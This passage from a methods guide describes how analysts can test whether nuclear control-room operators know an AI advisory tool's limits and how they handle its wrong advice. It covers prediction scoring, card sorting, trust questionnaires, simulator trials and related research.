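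For each case, the operator writes down what the tool will display, whether it will be right, how sure they are from 0 to 100, and why. At two minutes a case, this takes 40 minutes. The analyst holds back the answers until the end so that the operator doesn't learn the tool's limits during the test.

Asking operators to predict the tool's output is a quick, scorable way to measure whether they can anticipate it, but it doesn't show whether they understand the reason. An operator may correctly expect a wrong message because "it's always bad after a shift change". Hoffman and colleagues therefore want a confidence rating and a written explanation with each prediction.

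A person who can describe an AI well may also predict its behaviour badly. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) tested people who watched an AI play games with either its original explanations or a redesigned version. Those who saw the redesigned version scored higher on describing the AI's behaviour, but over 17 predictions of its next move, they did no better than the others and may have done worse.

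Language models need a different version of the test, because their answers vary. Lybeck and colleagues asked an assistant three times, in different words, for the stiffness of a nuclear alloy. It gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, all reasonable at room temperature. None of the answers mentioned temperature, although the stiffness drops to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. When they asked what mattered most, its answer was temperature. An analyst could show operators a question like this and ask them to predict what the answer will leave out.

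### Scoring the predictions

Suppose that an operator predicts whether the AI will be right in 20 cases. It is right in 12 and wrong in 8.

| | AI right (12) | AI wrong (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator predicted "right" | 11 | 6 |
| Operator predicted "wrong" | 1 | 2 |

The operator made 13 correct predictions out of 20, or 65 per cent, but would have scored 60 per cent by writing "right" on every page. The operator foresaw only 2 of the 8 failures, or 25 per cent (right-hand column), and this is the figure that matters for safety.

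A second operator might also make 13 correct predictions and score 65 per cent, but by foreseeing 6 of the failures and wrongly expecting failure in 5 of the other 12 cases. The first operator needs to learn when the tool goes wrong, while the second already expects most of the failures but would spend a lot of time checking good advice.

The overall score gets more misleading as the tool gets better. With the tool that gave 20 wrong diagnoses in 400, and the same rates as before, the first operator would predict correctly on 88 per cent of the diagnoses and foresee 5 of the failures. The second would predict correctly on 59 per cent and foresee 15. Someone who knew nothing and always predicted "right" would score 95 per cent, higher than either operator. The analyst should therefore always report the two columns separately.

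The test set has to contain AI failures at a much higher rate than operators see in the plant, or there would be almost none to score. Operators should be told this before they start, because on an ordinary shift it is usually sensible to guess that the AI is right.

Eight failures are still too few to judge an operator's competence. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 out of 8 runs from about 3 to 65 per cent, which is only enough to start a conversation with the operator. Results from ten operators on the same cases are more useful, particularly if the analyst groups them by the AI limit each case tests. If nine of the ten miss every failure that starts with a faulty sensor, the training has a gap.

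### Sorting cases, and inventing one

In the sorting test, the analyst puts each case on a card and asks the operator to sort the cards into two piles, "trust" and "check". Each card shows only what the operator would see on the board, including the AI's message, and not the true state of the plant. The operator then explains the piles, and the analyst notes the operator's words to learn which features of a case the operator attends to.

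Some operators will put every card under "check" because it is always the safe answer. Limiting them to six "check" cards out of 20 makes them choose, as they must on a busy shift when nobody has time to check everything.

What the test can reveal depends on the cards. Block and Ragan describe a study in which physics students were given a problem and picked the one they would solve most similarly. Their choices showed whether they went by surface features or by the physics. An analyst can do the same with pairs of cards. In one pair, a level channel drifts low on both cards, but the tool reads that channel on only one of them. In another pair, one card is about the pressuriser and the other is about a steam generator, so they look unrelated. But on both, a faulty sensor misleads a controller, and the controller's response then looks like a second piece of evidence. Operators who understand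 the limit will put the first two cards in different groups and the second two in the same group.

Card sorting shows how an operator groups situations, but little about the sequence of events in each one. An operator might also put a card in the right pile because the readings look odd, without knowing anything about the tool.

In the last of the case-based tests, the analyst asks the operator to make up a plant condition that the tool would misdiagnose, and to say what the tool would display and which indication would reveal the error. The analyst then runs the condition through the tool on a simulator. If the tool does misdiagnose it, that is strong evidence that the operator knows the limit, because the operator had to come up with it without a list to choose from. If the tool diagnoses it correctly, the case may expose a superstition of the kind that the knowledge audit can collect.

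This test provides little information about limits the operator didn't mention. Some operators will also invent an unusual accident when a drifting sensor would be a good enough example, so the analyst should ask for a second case that could happen this year.

Researchers can create a limit to be sure that it exists. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), researchers impaired one capability of an AI system that answers questions about pictures, then asked users to work out which one. On a plant simulator, an analyst could freeze one of the advisory tool's inputs, let the operator watch a dozen messages, and ask what is wrong with the tool.

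### Drawing the inputs and teaching a trainee

In the drawing test, the operator has ten minutes to draw the tool and each instrument it reads as boxes on a blank sheet, with arrows wherever one instrument's reading can change another's. The analyst then goes through the boxes one at a time and asks the operator what the tool would do if that component failed.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking such answers into single statements and counting how many also appear in an expert's version. For the invented leak detector, the expert's version has five:

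- It reads the controlling level channel.
- It reads the charging flow.
- It doesn't read the other two channels.
- It doesn't read the pressure.
- The charging flow depends on the controlling channel.

An operator who draws all three channels, the flow, and the pressure, but no arrows between them, scores two out of five. Extra boxes are the most dangerous errors in such a drawing, so the analyst should count them as well as the matching statements.

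A drawing can show clearly what an operator thinks the tool is connected to, which few other methods do. It doesn't show whether the operator can use that knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people with adequate diagrams were no better at prediction, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even wrong understanding of it. For this reason, they recommend using more than one method.

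People often assume that a system uses the same cues as they do. Tullio, Dey and colleagues, in *How it Works*, put screens outside four managers' offices that showed software's estimate of whether the manager was interruptible, based on sound, computer activity and similar signals. Staff had always judged this by whether the door was open and who was inside, neither of which the software could sense. They interviewed eight staff over six weeks. By the end, the staff had dropped many of their mistaken ideas about what the software sensed, but their broader beliefs about how it reached an estimate hardly changed, even when they met contrary evidence. Half the screens listed the signals behind each estimate, but this simple feedback did not seem to be enough to speed up the learning.

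The study was small and the stakes were low, but it suggests that operators will learn a tool's inputs from experience sooner than they learn its logic. The operator in the sample interview assumed that the software used all three level channels, which is the same sort of assumption the office staff made.

In the teaching test, the operator has five minutes to explain the tool to a colleague playing a trainee. The trainee then asks three prepared questions: what does the tool look at, what happens if one of those inputs is broken, and when should I not believe it? The analyst records the answers and scores them in the same way as the drawing. The test brings out the operator's reasons and the rules they would pass on to others. However, it favours people who talk well, and a fluent operator may just repeat the vendor's course.

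When an operator explains the AI's behaviour as if it were a person, this is a warning sign that they misunderstand it. For example, saying that the leak detector "gets flustered when there's a lot going on" describes how a person might fail and doesn't teach a trainee how the detector works. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that many experienced players of the computer game StarCraft 2 explained the behaviour of an AI they worked with in human terms, and that their wrong ideas were surprisingly persistent. Contrasting examples of good and bad AI behaviour helped to correct these ideas, so an analyst could use pairs of sorting cards for training after the test.

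Operators who struggle to start from a blank sheet or speak in front of a trainee can correct a text instead. In what Hoffman and colleagues call the *glitch detector* task, the analyst writes a short explanation containing deliberate errors, such as "the tool compares the three level channels and reports a leak when they fall together". Operators who share the false belief will not notice the error.

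Hoffman and colleagues think that 10 to 12 representative people are enough for the drawing and teaching tests, and that if the results agree with performance, later studies can measure performance alone. To follow changes over time, Block and Ragan propose that users repeatedly write short entries describing a pattern they have noticed and their explanation for it. Control room operators could write two lines at the end of any shift in which the tool displayed something.

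### Nuclear crews that misjudged themselves

In *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, researchers at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway studied how trust in automation relates to *meta-cognitive accuracy*, meaning how well people judge their own performance during a complex task. They analysed data from simulator runs. In some scenarios operators could recognise the situation and apply a known rule (rule-based), and in others they had to reason the problem out (knowledge-based).

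In the knowledge-based scenarios, operators' trust in the automation was highly correlated with bias in how they judged their own performance. Those with high trust overestimated their performance, those with low trust underestimated it, and those with intermediate trust judged it realistically. In the rule-based scenarios, there was no correlation.

The researchers take this to mean that trust affects self-assessment. Some people may instead rate everything highly, including themselves and the automation, but then the pattern should also appear in the rule-based scenarios. The data can't rule out that operators trusted the automation more because they felt they were doing well.

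The analysis covered automation in general, and it measured operators' knowledge of themselves rather than of the machine. It is still relevant to AI advice, because a leak message that contradicts the instruments puts a crew in a knowledge-based situation. If the Halden pattern holds there, the operators who rely most on the tool will also be the most satisfied with their own performance and the least likely to volunteer for a test. An analyst can easily check for this pattern by asking operators, before they see the results, how many of the failures they think they foresaw.

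### Learning an AI partner's limits

The most relevant experiment is in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023). It had two phases, each with 90 members of the public working online. Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should land along a proposed path. They judged the path from six charts, saw whether the AI agreed, and then made a final decision. They did this ten times after six practice rounds.

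Some participants saw only the charts. Others first saw three screens about conditions at Mars, covering satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of this group also had to answer questions about the screens. In the first phase the AI was always right. In the second it was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather, a pattern the participants had to discover for themselves.

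In the second phase, people who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong (*p* = 0.0006). Their agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40 per cent, where the ideal was zero. But their ratings of the AI's capabilities did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the charts (*p* = 0.48).

The journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, concludes that participants could pinpoint the AI's limitations. That conclusion goes beyond what the study measured. Srivastava and colleagues recorded agreement, changes of mind and questionnaire answers, but did not ask anyone to name the weather in which the AI failed. Participants who could see a dust storm may have disagreed with the AI because they made a better decision about the landing, without having learned anything about the AI. They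 also had little chance to learn, because they found out whether their decisions were correct only in the practice rounds. Asking them at the end when the AI goes wrong would have helped to show whether they had learned its limits or had only made better decisions about the landings.

A follow-up study, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), compared the screens with a one-sentence explanation of the AI's verdict, using data from 180 people, including some of the earlier groups. With either kind of help, people made the right decision about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent without. Those who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the AI more often. Trust ratings stayed close to 1 on a scale from −3 to 3 in every group.

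Both studies tested novices, who had no time limit and faced no consequences for wrong decisions. They are decent evidence that showing people the conditions behind a recommendation helps them reject a bad one, but weak evidence about how licensed operators learn a tool's limits over months.

### What trust questionnaires measure

In a trust questionnaire, people rate statements about a system, usually after using it. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed many of these questionnaires. The shortest has two questions, whether you trust the system and whether you are prepared to rely on it. Some are too specific to reuse, such as one for robots that asks whether the machine is friendly. Several are statistically reliable (their items give consistent results), but this doesn't show that people with high scores know when to doubt the machine.

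A single rating also mixes several kinds of trust. Yamani and colleagues describe a model with three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, *situational* trust varies with things like workload, and *learned* trust comes from reputation and experience. Two operators with identical knowledge of a leak detector may give it different scores because one likes new technology. Hoffman and colleagues point out that nearly all the questionnaires treat trust as a fixed quantity measured once at the end, and recommend repeating a few items during the work.

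Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. They argue that trust ratings can't replace this measure, because someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it, or follow an accurate one without judging its advice. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

Questionnaires are still useful because they take two minutes, and a sudden fall in scores after a software update would be worth investigating. The GridOptions trust score shows that users were fairly positive about the tool, but not whether they knew its limits.

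### Why trust, knowledge and behaviour diverge

A trust rating is roughly an average over everything a tool does, so it doesn't show whether an operator knows the particular situations in which the tool fails. An operator can correctly rate a leak detector 6 out of 7 because it is nearly always right, yet not know that a faulty level channel will make it give wrong results. Another may rate it 3 because of two false messages last winter, caused by a fault the vendor has since corrected.

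A control room with good cross-checking habits may also handle wrong advice well even if its operators do badly on the prediction test. In the sample interview, the crew caught the wrong diagnosis because the supervisor was following the leak procedure and asked for the pressure, not because anyone doubted the tool.

Operators can know a limit of the AI and still not act on it for ordinary reasons, such as a supervisor who is already halfway through the wrong procedure. A less obvious reason is that they know the limit in a form that is hard to use. An operator may have learned that the leak message is wrong when the controlling channel has failed, and would say so in any interview. To use this in the control room, the operator must first suspect that the channel has failed, and the message makes that suspicion less likely. The rule "Don't believe a leak message if the pressure is steady"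 is cruder and has exceptions, but the operator can check it on the board. When scoring any of the tests, the analyst should therefore record both whether the operator can name the limit and whether they can name an indication that would reveal it.

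## Simulator experiments with wrong advice

An operator who can name the reading that would expose a wrong diagnosis may still not look at it when the diagnosis appears. To find out, an analyst has to run an event on a simulator and display wrong advice. In the simplest experiments, only the advice is wrong, so operators can discover the error by checking the instruments. The pressuriser case is a poor first experiment because one of its instruments is also faulty, so a crew that misdiagnoses the event may have trusted either the instrument or the software.

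### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

An experimenter can measure over-reliance and under-reliance as rates:

over-reliance = wrong messages that operators followed ÷ wrong messages displayed

under-reliance = right messages that operators rejected ÷ right messages displayed

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates don't mean much separately, because a crew that always ignores the tool scores zero for over-reliance and 100 per cent for under-reliance, and a crew that always follows it scores the reverse.

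*Automation bias* is a tendency to accept a computer's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that researchers sometimes use the term as a synonym for over-reliance. The distinction is useful because over-reliance is something an operator does, and automation bias is one possible reason for it. An operator who checks three readings, finds them ambiguous and follows the system's wrong advice has over-relied without showing automation bias.

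The bias can make people do something wrong because the computer prompted it, or miss something because it gave no prompt. An early experiment with a cockpit aid measured both. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), participants made errors 65 per cent of the time when the computer gave a deliberately false prompt that the flight instruments contradicted. When it failed to prompt an action that the gauges clearly showed was needed, the error rate was 41 per cent. People without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events.

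The second result is easy to overlook when planning a control room trial. A diagnostic tool that displays nothing during a real leak also gives wrong advice if the crew takes the blank screen as a sign that all is well.

### Choosing the error

The easiest error to program is a tool that stops working for no reason. Skraaning and Jamieson, who work on simulator experiments for the Halden project, argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions of automation failure were often too narrow or too broad to be useful in research. They started from aviation accidents. Skraaning wrote in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024) that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

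They built a taxonomy of failure mechanisms from such cases. Three groups cover failures that automation introduces, and a fourth covers human and organisational slips. The examples in the last column are invented, and in all of them the instruments work correctly.

| Group | A mechanism from the taxonomy | A version for a pressuriser trial |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failures | A programming error produces inaccurate output | An update swaps two labels, so a real leak appears as "level channel failure" |
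| Systemic automation failures | Automation works as intended but outside its design basis | The tool learned from full-power data and reads the normal, lower level during start-up as "coolant leak" |
| Human-automation interaction breakdowns | The way a plant uses the automation makes it seem more capable than it is | Trainers say that the tool finds any leak, but it cannot detect one in the letdown line and stays blank |
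| Human and organisational slips | An operator sets the automation up wrongly | Someone leaves the tool in its shutdown setting, and its diagnoses don't fit a running plant |

The same false message could come from any of these mechanisms. The commentator Loft asked how an elementary failure that gives inaccurate output differs from a breakdown in which automation gives misleading support. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had sorted mechanisms by their nature, not by their effect on the operator. An elementary failure is a loss of function, while a breakdown is a weakness in how people and automation work together.

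The important difference for an experimenter is whether the crew could have foreseen the error. Operators can learn that the tool is unreliable during start-up, so the start-up case tests whether crews use what they know of the AI's limits. Nobody can foresee swapped labels, so that case tests whether crews check advice they have no reason to doubt.

Fifteen commentaries responded to the taxonomy, and much of the argument was about how much to count as a failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a system of many people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that a definition covering every unwanted outcome would be very hard to turn into an experiment. This is a good reason to use a narrower definition in simulator studies, but a weaker one in accident investigations. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues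 (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a different classification, based on Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour.

Endsley, another commentator, objected that the taxonomy did not link causes to effects and that there was no evidence that its categories affect people differently. Skraaning and Jamieson rejected the first objection because they thought it called for a different kind of model, but they accepted the second. They hope to collect that evidence at Halden. Skraaning describes experiments there in which single operators face systemic failures on a simulated small reactor. In one type of scenario, the automation masks a plant fault while pursuing its own goals.

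Chiou doubted that a list of failures would show how to prevent them, but suggested in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that it could help identify hazards during testing, which is how an analyst would use it here. Two other commentators, Smith and Spencer, had already used a similar list to write interview questions that prompted aviation specialists to invent difficult simulator scenarios. An analyst could do the same with operators and the tool's developers. Scenarios could also come from the cases that operators make up to fool the tool during tests of their knowledge.

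None of the fifteen commentaries defended the failures that researchers usually test. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving and found 93 failures that fit the taxonomy. In most of these, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two studies used a systemic failure.

### Mixing right and wrong advice

Like the paper mock-ups, a trial should include some wrong advice, but most of its messages should be right. Loft criticised experimenters, himself included, for usually scattering a fixed number of failures at random, so that participants can learn only how often the automation fails. He observed that operators in aviation and defence learn the circumstances in which it fails and can predict when they will have to step in. A trial meant to resemble a plant should therefore tie the errors to a condition, such as start-up, and give crews a chance to learn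 the pattern.

The analyst can simulate the AI instead of using a working one. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* to control what the AI recommended. They gave 35 medical providers 12 timed cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a life-saving intervention. Providers made more correct decisions with the AI's information and recommendations than with no support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The AI's information alone made no significant difference. As with the prediction test, a control room trial should report the cases with wrong advice separately.

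Here is an invented design for a trial of this kind. Each crew handles five events of about 20 minutes. The fifth is the same for everyone, a slow leak from the coolant piping. All three level channels fall, the pressure falls, and the water level in the reactor building sump rises. The analyst draws lots to divide the crews into three groups:

- **Right advice:** the tool is right in all five events and displays "coolant leak" in the last.
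- **Wrong advice:** the tool is right in the first four events but displays "level channel failure" in the last.
- **No tool:** the crew handles all five events without it.

The experiment needs a group without the tool. If three crews in the wrong-advice group are slow to find the leak, the analyst needs to know how many would have been slow anyway.

The analyst also has to decide before the first run what counts as following the advice. Opening the procedure for failed level instruments would count. Switching the controller to another channel might not, because a careful crew could do that as a precaution while looking for a leak. The simulator's log can supply other measures. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, took several from a simulated chemical plant, including operators' reaction times and the number of process screens and procedures they opened.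 If crews open fewer process screens after a message than crews without the tool do in the same minutes, the advice is probably cutting their search short.

### Recording the operator's view before the advice

The final decision doesn't show what the advice changed. Suppose that 30 operators, working alone, each receive the same wrong diagnosis, and that the analyst has noted what each one thought just before it appeared. These figures are invented:

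| View just before the advice | Operators | Ended with the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 14 | 2 |
| No diagnosis yet | 12 | 7 |
| Already had the same wrong diagnosis | 4 | 3 |

Twelve of the 30 (40 per cent) finished with the wrong diagnosis, but only two of them gave up a correct one. Three had already made the mistake on their own. The other seven had no diagnosis when the message came, just as the ship operators often had none when they knew something was wrong. Training in how to overrule the software would do little for these seven, who would need to get into the habit of reading the board first.

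Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. This made them less likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and they found such systems less useful. If experimenters stop every operator to ask "what do you think is happening?", the trial may therefore underestimate over-reliance and overestimate under-reliance.

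One way around this is to use the short updates that supervisors often call, in which each operator reports what they see. If the supervisor holds one at a fixed time in every run, shortly before the message, the analyst learns the crew's view without asking an artificial question. The update still makes people think, so the analyst should leave it out for some crews and compare the results. Crews should also have the same time between the message and when they must act. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved away from wrong predictions more readily when they had longer to decide.

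### The replay interview

After the run, the analyst knows what the crew did and perhaps what it thought beforehand. A replay interview, in which the operator comments on a recording of the run, can help show what the operator was thinking in between. Published control room trials have used similar methods. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes simulator trials at Idaho National Laboratory in which an independent consultant led a discussion after each scenario, with the same questions each time and room for others, while several observers took notes. In a later session the operators thought aloud as they worked. The procedure below adds a recording and some precautions for AI advice, and nobody has yet tested it in this form.

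The interview starts as soon as the run ends, before the instructor explains what was wrong with the plant. Each member of the crew has a separate interview, or waits without discussing the run. The operator first tells the story from memory, as in the critical decision method. The interviewer then plays the recording, with the displays as they were and the crew's voices, and stops it at four points:

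1. Just before the message appeared: what did you think was happening?
2. Just after it appeared: what were you looking at?
3. At the next display or reading the operator turned to: what did you expect to find there?
4. When the crew settled on a course of action: what would have made you change your mind?

The interviewer shouldn't mention the AI until the operator does or the four stops are over. The interviewer reveals what really happened only after that.

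A recording also shows things the operator missed. A ceiling camera may have recorded the sump reading while the operator had their back to it, and after watching the video the operator may sincerely but wrongly remember seeing it. The interviewer should ask, "Did you notice that then, or only now?", and compare the answer with the first account. Having operators think aloud as they work avoids relying on memory, but an operator who has to keep talking may check more carefully than usual, and the talking may interfere with the crew's conversation.

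The interviews can show that crews with identical logs acted for different reasons. Suppose two crews both reject the message "level channel failure" within a minute. In one, an operator saw all three channels falling together and knew that three instruments rarely fail at once. In the other, the supervisor has never liked the tool and rejects most of what it displays. The first crew would probably accept a correct message, but the second might not.

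As in interviews about past events, the analyst has to ask crews the same questions when the advice was right as when it was wrong. Crews should also know from the start that the tool can make mistakes, as it can in the plant. At the end of the session, the analyst should tell them which messages were scripted so that they don't go back to work with a false idea of the real tool.

### Computerised procedures at Halden

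The most relevant published results from nuclear simulators concern computerised procedure systems, which display the steps of a procedure and check plant readings to see whether each step's requirement is met, but don't diagnose anything. In the system that the Halden researchers studied, a green tick means the requirement is met and a red cross means it isn't. The researchers made the automatic check show ticks for unmet requirements and crosses for met ones, and watched whether participants noticed.

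*Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) reports that non-licensed operators at a training centre noticed when the system wrongly marked a step as unmet, but not when it wrongly marked a step as met. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study that also covered the loss of the marker for the current step and the loss of the whole system.

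When an operator is working through a list, a false red cross stops the work, and the operator has to look at the reading to decide what to do. A false green tick lets the operator move on, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to go back to the reading, so the error can go unnoticed even if the operator would recognise the contradiction at a glance.

A follow-up study at a plant's training simulator didn't find the problem, and the crew checked everything. Bye attributes this to work practices, since the plant's rules for conducting operations require that style of work and the plant trains for it. He argues more generally that a new technology affects performance through the way a crew works with it, and that researchers should test the technology and the work practices together.

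This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two groups differed in several ways besides their working rules. The people in the follow-up worked at a plant, so they probably had more experience and knew the equipment better. They may also have been more careful because researchers were watching. Bye's slides don't give the number of participants in either study, and the phrase "the crew" leaves it unclear whether more than one crew took part in the second. A better test would have half the crews at one plant follow a rule to confirm every tick on the board, with the same false ticks for both halves.

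Even if work practices explain the result, they may not hold up under pressure. Bye asks how the checking affects workload and what would happen in more complex situations. He cites a Korean study in which confirmation tasks in computerised procedures increased the supervisor's workload. If a procedure has 30 ticked steps and each confirmation takes ten seconds, checking alone takes five minutes, longer than the pressuriser crew had between the message and the isolation of the letdown line.

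Bye's other results give a reason to run a complex version of any scenario as well as a simple one. Crews rated higher for team thinking diagnosed a complex accident faster (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time), but in a typical accident the rating had almost no relation to speed (0.01). Another Halden study looked at the shift technical advisor, an engineer who is supposed to give the crew an independent opinion. The advisors didn't improve general performance, plausibly because they joined in the crew's work and took on tasks from the supervisor. An advisor who watched by video from another room seemed to have a better overview. Anyone who relies on an advisor to catch wrong advice should check whether the advisor sees the AI's message before forming an opinion.

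### Joint activity testing with nurses and students

The largest experiment on this list was in nursing rather than in a control room. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) used *joint activity testing*, which evaluates people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. Researchers at Ohio State University, including David Woods, who wrote the 1985 article on expert systems, developed the method in 2020.

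Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. All four versions of the display showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. One had no AI help, one added the AI's prediction of an emergency as a percentage, one added notes marking the relevant data, and one added both.

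*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones.

The score can fall by more than 100 per cent because it depends on how well people tell emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rate their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. A result 60 per cent better would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A result 100 per cent worse would close it, and at 120 per cent worse they would be slightly more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

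Without AI, participants had easily handled some of the cases where the algorithm did worst, but they lost that advantage when they saw a misleading prediction. The evidence against the prediction was on the same screen. Notes sometimes marked data that didn't support the prediction, but they made little difference when the prediction was also shown. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers think this happened because the prediction changed how people assessed the patient, not because people were lazy or deliberately left the work to the computer.

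The method applies to control rooms better than the percentages do. An analyst can include events that people handle well unaided but the tool handles badly, as these researchers did. The result also gives less reason to expect that listing reasons beside the diagnosis will protect a crew. A display that prints "level channel failure" in large type above three falling level readings is fairly similar to the nurses' screen.

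The experiment differs from a control room in other ways. Most participants were undergraduates. Each worked alone on a fixed set of data, whereas operators keep getting new evidence from the plant, and a falling pressure gets harder to ignore as it falls further. A crew also has colleagues and procedures, which can catch a mistake or commit everyone to it. The nurses gave a rating, while operators have to act. Xing and Hughes Green warned in their commentary on the taxonomy that simple laboratory tasks generally don't predict how people perform with automation in complex process control. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether professionals resist bad predictions better than students do, although the analysis took clinical experience into account.

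### Control room trials without wrong advice

Several experiments have put AI or similar software in front of people at simulated control rooms, but mostly to see whether it helps.

| Trial | Participants | Did the design include wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho operator support system, 2016 and 2017 | Three crews of three licensed operators | No, though some of the advice was vague |
| Formaldehyde plant, Amazu and colleagues | 92, mostly engineering students | No |
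| Computerised procedure, two levels of automation | Novice students working alone | No |

The Idaho system combined displays and procedures with fault diagnoses from PRO-AID, the Argonne program that engineers later connected to a language model. In the first session, two crews each faced the same fault on three versions of the control board. Comparing the versions is difficult because a crew that has already dealt with a fault knows what to look for.

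In the second session, the diagnoses came from PRO-AID itself. It detected a small leak in the letdown line after 18 seconds, while the first plant alarm would have come after 26 minutes. It couldn't pinpoint the fault or determine whether the pipe was broken or blocked. The operators found the early warning useful but said that highlighting the suspect components might draw attention away from the key reading, the reduced letdown flow. A wrong diagnosis this early would be hard to check because most of the board would still look normal, but the crew would also have plenty of time.

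A version for the turbine controls replaced any sensor reading it classified as wrong with its own estimate and displayed a message about the change. The operators' impressions were largely positive. If the software misclassified a healthy sensor's reading, however, it would replace a correct reading with a wrong one. A trial could show whether crews then look for the original reading elsewhere, but nobody seems to have run one.

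The formaldehyde experiments used more participants, who had less experience. Amazu and colleagues divided 92 volunteers, with an average age of 25, into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic control room display. The second also had a system that filtered out unimportant alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of these plus AI support. Each person dealt with three plant failures, such as a loss of nitrogen pressure in a methanol tank. The difference between the third and fourth groups shows the effect of the AI.

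Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people with and without the AI in the same simulated plant and found better performance and a lower workload with it. They also saw a potential for over-reliance and reduced situation awareness, although their abstract reports that awareness increased. Their scenarios tested plant failures but not wrong advice. Relying heavily on correct advice is what the designers wanted, so over-reliance remains a reasonable suspicion. Because the AI recommended specific values, an experimenter could run a simple follow-up by changing one to a harmful value and counting how many people enter it.

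*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) compared software that acted only when the operator approved each step with software that carried on unless the operator intervened. Overall workload was similar. With the second version, participants felt more time pressure (28 against 19 on a 100-point scale) but responded faster to a second task. The study measured trust with questionnaires. Repeating it with false ticks like those at Halden would be worthwhile, because operators have less time to catch one when the software carries on by itself.

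### How one error changes the next run

An operator who catches the tool in a mistake is likely to treat its next message differently. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early errors made people sceptical, and they later rejected good advice. A long run of correct messages can also make people stop checking. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with such effects of experience.

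They separate several effects that an ordinary comparison mixes together. Suppose that researchers measure how often crews reach the right diagnosis after many events, with these invented results:

| Crew's experience so far | Tool available now | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the tool | No | 70% |
| Never had the tool | Yes | 80% |
| Had the tool in every event | Yes | 74% |
| Had the tool in every event | No | 64% |

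The *immediate effect* is the change in performance when a crew first uses the tool, a gain of 10 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between crews used to the tool and crews new to it, a loss of 6 points. Together they make up the *global effect*, a gain of 4 points over never having the tool. The *skilling effect* is the difference between crews that have lost the tool after getting used to it and crews that never had it. The crews that lost it do 6 points worse, which suggests that they have lost some skill. A one-day trial would mostly measure the immediate effect and so overstate the tool's benefit after a year.

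Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all of these with a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. They assume that the tool itself doesn't change during the trial. A plant with half a dozen crews can't fill that many groups, but it can put the wrong advice in the last event, so that each crew gives one clean observation of how it handles a first error. If there is time for a second wrong message, the result is evidence of how a crew responds when it has just learned to be suspicious.

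Crews also talk to each other. If the first crew tells the second about the odd message in the last event, the second crew will already know about it when it appears. Asking crews not to discuss the sessions until everyone has finished helps, as does running the sessions close together.

A simulator can't easily reproduce months of reliable service from an advisory system. Showing a crew forty correct messages, each in its own 15-minute event, would take ten hours. Operators also expect something to go wrong in a simulator, because it usually does. Both differences probably make them more alert than on an ordinary night shift, so short trials are more likely to underestimate over-reliance than to overestimate it.

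### What a dozen crews can prove

Ulrich and colleagues used discussion instead of performance statistics because licensed operators are scarce and expensive. A trial with 12 crews would be large for this field, but even if none of them followed the wrong advice, the true rate of following it could still be as high as 22 per cent.

If each crew has a chance *p* of following the advice, the chance that *n* independent crews all resist it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that the data still allow, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

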